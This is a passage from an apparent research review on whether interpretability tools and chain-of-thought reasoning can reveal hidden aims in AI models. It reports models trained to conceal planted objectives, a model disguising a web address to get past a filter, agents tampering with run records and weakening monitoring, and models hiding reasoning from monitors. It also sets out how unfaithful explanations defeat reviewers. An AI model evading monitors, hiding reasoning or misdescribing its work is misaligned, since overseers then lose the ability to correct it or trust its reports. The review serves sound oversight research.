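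One reader doubted that this would be a problem in practice if researchers put enough effort into creating suitable data. That seems reasonable for today's models. But to separate the two habits, researchers need cases where people are wrong and somebody knows it, and these become harder to find when the system knows more than anyone who could label them.

Nobody in this dispute thinks current autoencoders identify all of a model's concepts. Marks regards them as a sophisticated way of grouping similar activations, and he argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions of it should be useful already. Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for investigating puzzling behaviour. They also welcomed a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, in which narrow features less often activate in place of broader ones. But Matryoshka was one of the three designs that missed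 more than 90% of the rare directions in the artificial experiment.

### What the methods leave out

A heat map normally comes with no estimate of how much it fails to explain. Researchers can measure this for the newer methods, which is an improvement, although the measures differ too much to compare directly.

| Method | Share unexplained |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B (Korznikov and colleagues) | About 15% of variation in activations |
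| Circuit-tracing substitute, before correction (Ameisen and colleagues) | Different next word on 50% of test prompts |
| Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | 20–40% of variation in activations |

The circuit-tracing figure comes from a sample made deliberately difficult by excluding words that the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence. Adding corrections to the substitute model for a single prompt makes its output match the original's, but the corrections are unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that the two models can produce the same output through different mechanisms, so they test their graphs on the original model.

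The part of a model's activity that an autoencoder leaves unexplained may be important even if it is small. An autoencoder could account for 99% of the variation in that activity and still miss something that determines the model's behaviour in one case out of a million.

### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

Unlike heat maps, descriptions in words can make false statements. In the rhyme experiment, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that invented details like this were common and did not become rarer with training.

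The loss helps to explain why the descriptions contain false details. If a text concerns Korean royal history, a description that names a chronicle the text never mentions can still help the reconstructor find roughly the right activation, because the name evokes the right subject. Claims about a text's general theme were therefore true more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more reliable.

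Reading the prompt lets researchers check claims about the prompt, but not claims about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that claims about reasoning could contain the same kind of error, and recommends confirming them with independent methods. The paper also notes that its own method is impractical for an entire long conversation because it must write hundreds of words or parts of words for every activation.

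The two copies might also develop a private code, so that ordinary-looking sentences carry information a human reader would miss. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the plain meaning seems to carry most of the information. The researchers still think much longer training would probably produce a code.

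The researchers checked descriptions of something unobservable, such as test awareness, by changing conditions that ought to affect it. They compared tests with real conversations, steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was in a test, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Signs of test awareness in the descriptions generally rose and fell as expected, even when the model wrote nothing about being tested. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something real, but it doesn't establish how much awareness there is. In one test, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own writing did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 points in a response of several thousand words.

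The result can also depend on which layer researchers examine. In a model with a planted motive, descriptions of a layer just before the middle mentioned the motive, while descriptions of a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. A developer who didn't already know about the motive would have no obvious way to tell which layer to trust.

### Which failures remain

The better-tools objection is right about individual claims that researchers have tested properly. A researcher who thinks a model plans to write "rabbit" can change the plan and see what the model writes, whereas a doctor who thinks a heat map shows pneumonia cannot change what the network detected in the lung and run it again. If the researcher has stated the concept and the expected effect in advance, and changing a random direction doesn't produce the same effect, she has learned something about how this model works. Such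 a result depends on what the model has learned, whereas guided backpropagation's maps could look much the same after the network's learned weights were randomized.

Most results from the newer methods have not been tested this way. Feature labels can still be convincing for the wrong reasons, as heat maps were, and explanations still depend on choices with no clearly right answer, such as the layer, the dictionary or the wording of a question. Better tools also do little to help readers who misjudge a correct explanation, like the clinicians who saw that a model was relying on bones and followed its advice anyway.

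These methods also have some dangers that heat maps don't. A false sentence about a model's motives is easier to believe than a vague patch of colour. A flexible enough search can find an intervention that works without identifying the model's own concepts. And because training favours common features, the methods are most likely to miss rarely used ones, which might include a hidden aim. A finding that survives a good experiment can be much stronger evidence than a heat map, but failing to find a feature is still weak evidence that the model lacks it.

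## Have these methods found hidden aims in tests where the answer was known?

Failing to find a hidden aim would be stronger evidence that there is none if we knew how often the same methods find hidden aims that do exist. Researchers can measure this only when someone already knows the system's aims, which is not normally the case.

### Why nobody can look up an intention

Suppose a travel company's chatbot tells a customer that a ticket is refundable when it isn't. The model may have misread the fare rules. It may be following the company's instructions to act like an eager salesman. Or it may have read the rules correctly and be lying to close the sale. The customer sees the same sentence in each case. A radiologist who is unsure whether a shadow is a tumour can order a biopsy, but no test settles which explanation of the chatbot's answer is right. Asking the model doesn't help much, since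 a model that lies about the ticket can also lie about its reasons. The developer's records don't settle it either, because a model can learn an aim that nobody rewarded.

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to behave in some hidden way and to deny it. Investigators who don't know the hidden behavior then study the model, and the first group, which knows the answer, marks their conclusions right or wrong. Adebayo and colleagues did much the same when they planted hospital tags in X-rays. The value of a tool is its uplift, meaning how much more often investigators succeed with it than without it.

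### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks, who defended sparse autoencoders against the DeepMind team's results, ran the best-known game with colleagues in 2025. They trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that score its answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about systematic flaws in these programs, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws, and it began exploiting others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had a general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal that aim.

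*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a test in which three of four teams found a model's hidden aim. The fourth team could only converse with the model, while the successful teams could examine its internals and training data. Their evidence included features from a sparse autoencoder, prompts that tricked the model into revealing the aim, and searches of the training data.

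This was a real success, but it doesn't show how much studying the model's internals helped. The winning teams also had the training documents, which openly described the flaws of reward models. A developer can search its own training data too, but an aim that arises by accident may not be described there. The game also covered only one model, and a team can't repeat it after learning the answer.

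### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator, so the test can be repeated. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. One copy quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another tries to make users emotionally attached to it. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate replies that revealed nothing or by doing this and also penalising confessions. These combinations produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

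The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools did not use the model's internals. One had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model supplying many different openings, and this raised success to 58.0%. Similar tools reached 53.2% by having the target write the user's next message and 51.6% by having it continue a reply that someone else had begun.

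The five tools that used the model's internals helped on the easiest models and did slight harm on the hardest.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they discouraged confession | Average change from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Roughly none |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

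The averages hide some clear successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 by writing the start of the target's replies. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no internal tool helped to expose this. But when the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed the clue.

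Investigators often missed a hidden aim even when a tool had exposed evidence of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles. Steering a model towards honesty made it admit to misconduct it had not committed, so the investigator followed false leads and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it resembles the gap in Jabbour's trial between what the heat maps showed and what clinicians did.

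A more capable investigator might close some of the gap, but it would not change the fact that many of the planted behaviours in these games are hardly aims. One model, for example, only becomes more peppy as a conversation goes on. All the models are also told that they are "PRISM-4", a fictitious AI, so the investigator may be uncovering something closer to a role than to anything the model is trying to achieve. And since every model had something to find, we can learn little from the success rates about how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

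### What the auditor knows beforehand

Investigators in an auditing game at least know that there is a secret to find. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an auditor's briefing matters. The study used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents a scenario, a second acts in it, and judges score the second AI's behaviour from 1 to 10. It used no tools that examine a model's internals. One of the behaviours tested was reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks.

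Some auditors received a real software project as inspiration, a method other researchers had found makes scenarios more realistic. Average reward-hacking scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another, and stayed near the minimum for the other two. Other auditors received records of how the target behaved on a related benchmark, and scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But most of that increase also appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The auditors had apparently learned what sort of situation leads a model to cheat, and needed few details about the target itself.

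The increase disappeared when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently, and neither kind of briefing had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions. Even so, an auditor could report a low rate of cheating because of what it had read beforehand. Anyone measuring how much an internal tool helps therefore has to keep the briefing the same with and without the tool.

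### Secrets in the activations

A simpler test uses models that conceal a single fact. Karvonen and colleagues tried their activation oracles on 20 models that gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the text or in the models' training data. The oracles named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals. Other models followed coded instructions they had learned not to reveal, and the oracles identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

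The researchers asked one direct question each time, whereas the earlier methods needed pipelines tuned to each task. In two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that didn't look inside the model, which was to start a confession such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it. A 21% success rate is impressive for naming one word out of a whole vocabulary, but an overseer who relied on it would miss the secret about four times in five.

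### Does a tool add anything to what a model would tell us?

A tool for examining a model's internals may look useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built 720 small models to distinguish this from real usefulness. Each model made yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, following a hidden rule that used one to four of them. For instance, a model might violate a safety policy only when oversight was low and logging was off. Some models had learned to explain their true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently describe a false rule.

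An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The paper proves a limit on how much a tool can help with this:

$$\text{gain in accuracy}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

$Y$ is the model's decision on a new case $X$, $W$ is the tool's output, $D$ is the record of past decisions and $V$ is the model's own explanation. The quantity $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the investigator could work out from $X$, $D$ and $V$. If $I$ is 0.02 (in natural-log units), the gain is at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. If the model has explained its rule truthfully and completely, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

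When the explanations were true, prompting the model did at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The tools that helped were therefore the ones most similar to heat maps. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients track which inputs drove the decision, whereas the other tools' outputs mostly reflect the content of the inputs. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements.

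The models had only 2 billion parameters, and a short rule over ten labelled facts is very different from a plan. But the rules were simpler than anything an auditor would face in practice, so it is discouraging that the more elaborate methods added so little.

### Predicting what would change an answer

Tests with planted rules and secrets don't show how well the tools work on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd responses from ordinary language models and found their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, the names of a random-number function's inputs misled Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model misdescribed the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

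A good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict whether an edit to the conversation would change it. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Opus could consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and it didn't change when Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings. So the tools didn't help here, even though the investigator was more capable than the one in AuditBench.

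The predictor did use the tools' outputs, but the helpful and misleading ones cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness with planted rules, where most tools revealed what a model was processing but not what determined its answer.

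The researchers also re-examined four published successes of natural language autoencoders, including the discovery that mistranslated training data caused Claude's habit of answering in Russian. They found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved the developers time, but they might have thought of these causes without it.

The test excluded the most convincing kind of internal evidence. Predictors could read activations but not change them, because experimenting on the internals would have been too close to simply trying the edit. The tools may also be more useful for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a decision, but nobody could check the answers to those questions.

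### Are planted aims too easy to find?

The most serious objection to auditing games is that planting an aim leaves traces that a natural aim would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had gained unusual properties from further training on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on random web text unrelated to the planted property, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). This difference often revealed the property. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, it pointed to words like "culinary".

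An AI investigator with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The researchers found few or no traces of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can do slightly better by representing cakes whatever the text. In support of this, removing the difference made models worse at predicting the cake documents, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated training data hid the traces well enough that the investigators failed on average. It also weakened the planted beliefs, particularly in one model, which may partly explain why the traces faded.

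Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by making the planted behaviour about equally strong in models they had trained in different ways. The behaviours were harmless, such as steering talk of food towards Italian dishes or bringing up submarines in military discussions. With strength held constant, unrelated data no longer reliably hid them. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to read twice and easier twice, and made little difference in the other four.

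The more realistic methods made a larger difference. When the researchers worked the behaviour into the model's original training, it was usually among the hardest to detect. They also trained new models, called students, on the outputs of the altered ones. Oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the altered models but 16.3% of the time in the students, although the students displayed it about as often. In one group of students, they identified it 5.6% of the time. This may be because the students learned from text in a model's normal style and never saw the peculiar documents.

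This makes the successes in auditing games much less reassuring. The failures still count against the tools, because a method that cannot find an aim under easy conditions probably won't find one under hard ones. The objection also has limits, because Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters, and a fixation on submarines needn't be active unless the subject comes up. An aim that guided a capable system's choices across many tasks might have to be active much more often, and so might be easier to detect, but none of these experiments planted such an aim.

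Most of the better results also came from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead compared the target model with four unrelated models. They learned a dictionary of features from the four, used it to reconstruct the target's activity, and searched the part it could not reconstruct. The planted objective ranked first in all six runs, while two established methods failed to rank it first on the one target where they were tried. However, the objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand, an obsolete theory of astronomy and a parody religion, and no comparison model would share objectives that unusual.

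Wu and Che then applied the method to Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model in which they had planted nothing. The leftover activity included a cluster about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Strengthening or weakening the cluster changed how often the model refused political questions and how often it used law-and-order language, but had no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. This is some of the better evidence that internal methods can find a tendency nobody put there on purpose. However, the tendency is to frame politics in a certain way, which may not involve any goal. The method would also miss anything the target shares with the comparison models, and they could well all share an aim that arises from standard training methods.

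### Evidence from inside models in use

Developers can't wait for these disputes to end before releasing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports the company's safety tests, describes large-scale use of internal tools. For most of the later stages of training, probes for dishonesty, test awareness and other warning signs scanned every transcript. Claude sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. An AI investigator also used a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the model's activity seemed inconsistent with its written reasoning.

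In one conversation, a user asked about an image that the model had never received, and the model described it in detail. The transcript is enough to tell that the description was false, but not whether the model was confused or knowingly making it up, which was also the question in the refundable ticket case. The autoencoder repeatedly described the model as fabricating. In another case, the model disguised a web address to get past a filter, although its instructions forbade direct internet access. Its written reasoning presented this as a connection check, while the autoencoder described a trick to avoid the filter. The disguise was already good evidence of intent, even without examining the model's internals.

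Anthropic doesn't treat these descriptions as reliable readings of the model's thoughts. Even an accurate one shows only that the model associated its situation with some idea, which may not have affected its decision. The description of fabrication might reflect only the missing image. In another case, the model refused to continue a harmful text, and the autoencoder described it as suspecting a test. Anthropic said it could not tell whether the suspicion had contributed to the refusal.

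Experiments can provide more evidence about causes. Anthropic's researchers have suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in this model and in the earlier Claude Mythos Preview to see how behaviour changes, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. In a Mythos model, this increased deceptive behaviour by more than it had in other recent models. This suggests that the model had been more honest because it suspected it was being tested, which would make its test results too flattering. Confirming this would also require trying an equally strong push in a random direction.

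The probes' most practical contribution so far may be in sorting training transcripts, which are too numerous for any team to read in full. Developers used them to find some problems in time to fix them. But a probe's label doesn't always match what it catches. For example, a probe for boredom flagged a case in which the model had copied a reference solution from a project's history and presented the work as ordinary engineering.

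Internal evidence has had a less visible effect on the overall verdict. When Anthropic assessed Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing how models had behaved in incidents during cybersecurity tests. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the company found no coherent misaligned goals in that model. Anthropic's staff had far better access and more time than the investigator in AuditBench. But on the benchmark's hardest models, that investigator found the planted behaviour in only 22.2% of runs, even though it knew there was something to find.

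## Can a system's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

The models in AuditBench denied their planted behaviour because researchers had trained them to. A medical classifier's heat maps may be unfaithful, but nobody rewarded the classifier for maps that doctors like, so the errors come from the explanation method. A language model's training does reward text that people approve of, and its explanations are text. An agent with an aim its overseers would reject might also have reason to misdescribe its actions. Of all the differences between medicine and alignment, this one most strongly supports the sceptic's argument, because the explanations could be wrong in the ways their readers are least likely to notice.

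### Why hard problems may need written steps

Chain of thought can be good evidence of a model's reasoning, even without assuming the model is honest, because some reasoning requires it. A language model writes one token at a time, using a fixed number of layers for each. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. So no sequence of dependent steps inside the network can be longer than the number of layers. To carry out a longer sequence, the model has to write something down and read it back.

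If a model has 60 layers that can each do one step, a problem with 200 sequential steps takes at least four passes through the layers, so the model must write at least three tokens before it can answer. The answer to a long enough problem must therefore depend on some of the text, though three tokens may contain very little that a person would understand. On a short problem, the answer need not depend on the text at all.

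*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow a model's chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The paper treats faithfulness separately, since text can pass both tests and still misdescribe what the network did, like the schoolbook addition in the example from Barez and colleagues.

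### Planting a reason and looking for it in the text

Researchers cannot normally look up why a model gave an answer, but they can supply a reason themselves. They ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

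Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The hint stated that a certain option was correct. The table shows what happened when that option was wrong.

| Model | Chose the wrong option | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
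| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Following a hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the answer may well know it. But when the hint is wrong, a doctor would read a clinical argument for the wrong diagnosis with no sign of where the diagnosis came from. Claude was more open about the hint but no less likely to follow it. The researchers detected mentions of the hint by searching for typical phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones. They also tried a less direct cue, always putting the correct answer second in the worked examples, which barely affected the models.

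How often a model's account of its reasoning is found to mention a hint it used depends on the type of hint and the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored reasoning models both with Claude Sonnet as a judge and with a separate scoring pipeline.

| Type of hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (social pressure) | 35.5% | 68.6% |
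| Sycophancy (social pressure) | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader (rule-breaking) | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical (rule-breaking) | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sycophancy hints have the highest rate in one column and the second lowest in the other, so a figure for "faithfulness" means little without its scoring method. Under both methods, models usually acknowledged the rule-breaking hints, which are the closest of the five to what an overseer would worry about. These rates are averages across models that differed widely. By Sonnet's count, one model acknowledged consistency hints only 13.9% of the time.

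Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these experiments count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any summary in sentences must omit some of it. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Letting models use more computation to answer also made them mention hints far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

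This is a fair criticism of the label "unfaithful", but it helps the model's reputation more than it helps an overseer. She can accept an account that leaves out minor influences. But if it leaves out the factor that decided the answer, she will predict the model's behaviour wrongly, whatever researchers call the omission.

### Medical reasoning about a patient who has changed

Hints are an artificial influence, so researchers have also tested whether a model's reasoning responds to the facts of a case. Afolabi and colleagues required each reasoning step to quote a phrase from the question, then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which the researchers take as a sign that the stated reasons often weren't the real ones. But an exam question usually contains several clues that point to the same answer, so a model might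 use all of them and still give that answer when one is missing. The researchers accept that deleting single phrases gives only a lower bound on their influence.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited questions from four medical benchmarks by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding, or altering the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of cases, the model's reasoning did not mention the new detail and its answer stayed the same. For example, one model kept reasoning about acute mountain sickness after the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic".

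Keeping the answer was usually sensible, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But a doctor should be worried that the text often described a case she had not asked about. Xu and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning and had the models continue from there, and separately told the models to answer without any reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same in both tests.

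Most of the 14 models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the rate ranged from 26% to 96% across models. Three were commercial models whose reasoning the researchers could not see. The results fit the argument about layers, because if a model can answer an exam question without writing anything, its answer need not depend on what it writes. This is a concern for doctors who use a written rationale to check a routine answer, as the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues could. The results are much weaker evidence about problems that a model cannot solve without writing.

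### What happens when training rewards good explanations

Trying to fix unreliable explanations by rewarding models for good ones can backfire. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and half a point for reasoning that a reviewer likes. A shortcut gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the textbook method 85% of the time. The reviewer likes the textbook method but not the shortcut, and sees only the model's written explanation. The model then scores highest by using the shortcut and describing the textbook method, which earns 1.45 points on average, compared with 1.35 for actually using the textbook method.

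| Method the model uses | Method the model describes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 0.95 |
| Textbook | Textbook | 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.35 |
| Shortcut | Textbook | 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 |

Training strengthens whatever earns the most reward, so it pushes the model towards using the shortcut while describing the textbook method. The developer sees both accuracy and explanations improve. Without the half point, the model would earn 0.95 from the shortcut whatever it wrote, so training would not discourage a truthful description. The model needs no wish to deceive in this example, but it must be able to use one method while writing about another, which is easiest on problems it could solve without writing.

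Developers can create this pressure without meaning to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so if training rewards answers for looking good, the model may learn to make its reasoning look good too. Developers may also read the reasoning to find loopholes in their training tasks, then close them and train again. After several rounds, any remaining cheating may be the kind the reasoning doesn't reveal. Long reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of from human writing, may also gradually make the reasoning harder for people to read.

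The same paper identifies possible benefits of rewarding the reasoning directly. It might teach models to reason in safer ways, and it would let people supervise tasks whose results they cannot easily judge. But reviewers would be least able to grade reasoning reliably in smarter-than-human systems, where the second benefit is appealing because results are hardest to judge.

OpenAI tries not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has accidentally done so for several models. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough of this grading would reduce monitorability.

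### Less visible reasoning and more control over it

One of the monitorability tests that AISI reported in December 2026 measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技, whereas no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. The result weakens the assumption that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, although solving a competition problem silently isn't the same as silently planning to mislead someone.

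AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

OpenAI had earlier found that its reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. The news site Forkast reports that in OpenAI's later tests, a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, in reasoning of the same length. When researchers told the models to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's misbehaviour but less than 11% of Astra's. The test doesn't show whether Astra would evade oversight without being told to.

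Astra's sparser reasoning started a public argument. According to TNW (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called Astra's ability to solve hard problems "in its head" extremely concerning. Reports followed that OpenAI might have limited the visible reasoning on purpose to improve performance. OpenAI denied to Axios that the change was intentional. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a "race into unmonitorability".

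Pachocki also co-wrote a study that makes the question of intent less important. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes of both trends at OpenAI. Models reasoned better without written steps when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes to network design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

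Better prediction of text is one of the main things developers pay for. If it also lets models do more of their work without writing it out, visible reasoning will decline even at a company that wants to keep it, unless the company gives up some capability or finds another design. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor, and in one test that model wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, whereas a heat map doesn't change when a radiologist looks at it.

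### Can human approval test an explanation?

Research on persuasion suggests that people often won't recognise an unfaithful explanation when they read one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

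The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received eight hours of extra coaching. With those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

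Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. People who rated explanations by how much they felt they had learned would therefore reward false ones about as readily as true ones.

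Auditing a model differs from chatting about politics for a survey. The participants were members of the public who hadn't been asked to check anything, and many policy questions have no right answer. The AI had a smaller advantage with people who knew more about the issue, 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for those who knew less. Its influence also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so an auditor with time to reconsider might do better than one who has to decide on the spot. The result for the slowed-down AI suggests the precaution of making a system explain itself briefly and giving reviewers time to check each claim.

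Expertise helps people judge a system's answers, but fewer people have enough of it as systems improve. In another part of the study by Afolabi and colleagues, ten laypeople and five physicians rated the three models' answers to real patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated the models about equally. Even specialists would be closer to the laypeople's position when judging a smarter-than-human system. Hackenburg and colleagues list people who audit AI systems among those a misaligned system might try to persuade.

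Human approval is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful, and training on that approval makes it a worse one, because the system learns to produce explanations that people approve of. A reviewer who can check a claim against a file, a log or an experiment can judge it much more reliably, because a better-written explanation doesn't change that evidence.

### Checking the text against other evidence

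Written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only a model's actions and outputs. According to 凤凰网科技, some OpenAI agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent while they did so. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

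An admission in a system's written reasoning deserves more weight than the absence of one. If an agent writes that it is about to alter a log, somebody should stop it and check the log, even if the sentence doesn't perfectly describe its computation. If it writes nothing suspicious, it may have had nothing to hide, or it may have done the relevant reasoning without writing it down. How much weight to give the absence of suspicious text depends on how much the model could have done without writing, and AISI's mathematics test is one way to estimate that.

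A stated reason can also be checked against the facts. Järviniemi and colleagues checked Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated, and found similarly invalid justifications in models from other companies. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that accepted them would treat the behavior as an innocent mistake.

Experiments can measure how far the text influences the answer. Causal mediation analysis divides an influence into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that bypasses it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a hint raises the chance of answer B from 20% to 80%. Researchers take the reasoning the model wrote with the hint, attach it to the question without the hint, and let the model answer. The effect that passes through the text is

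$$P(B\mid q,c_{\text{hint}})-P(B\mid q,c_{\text{plain}})$$

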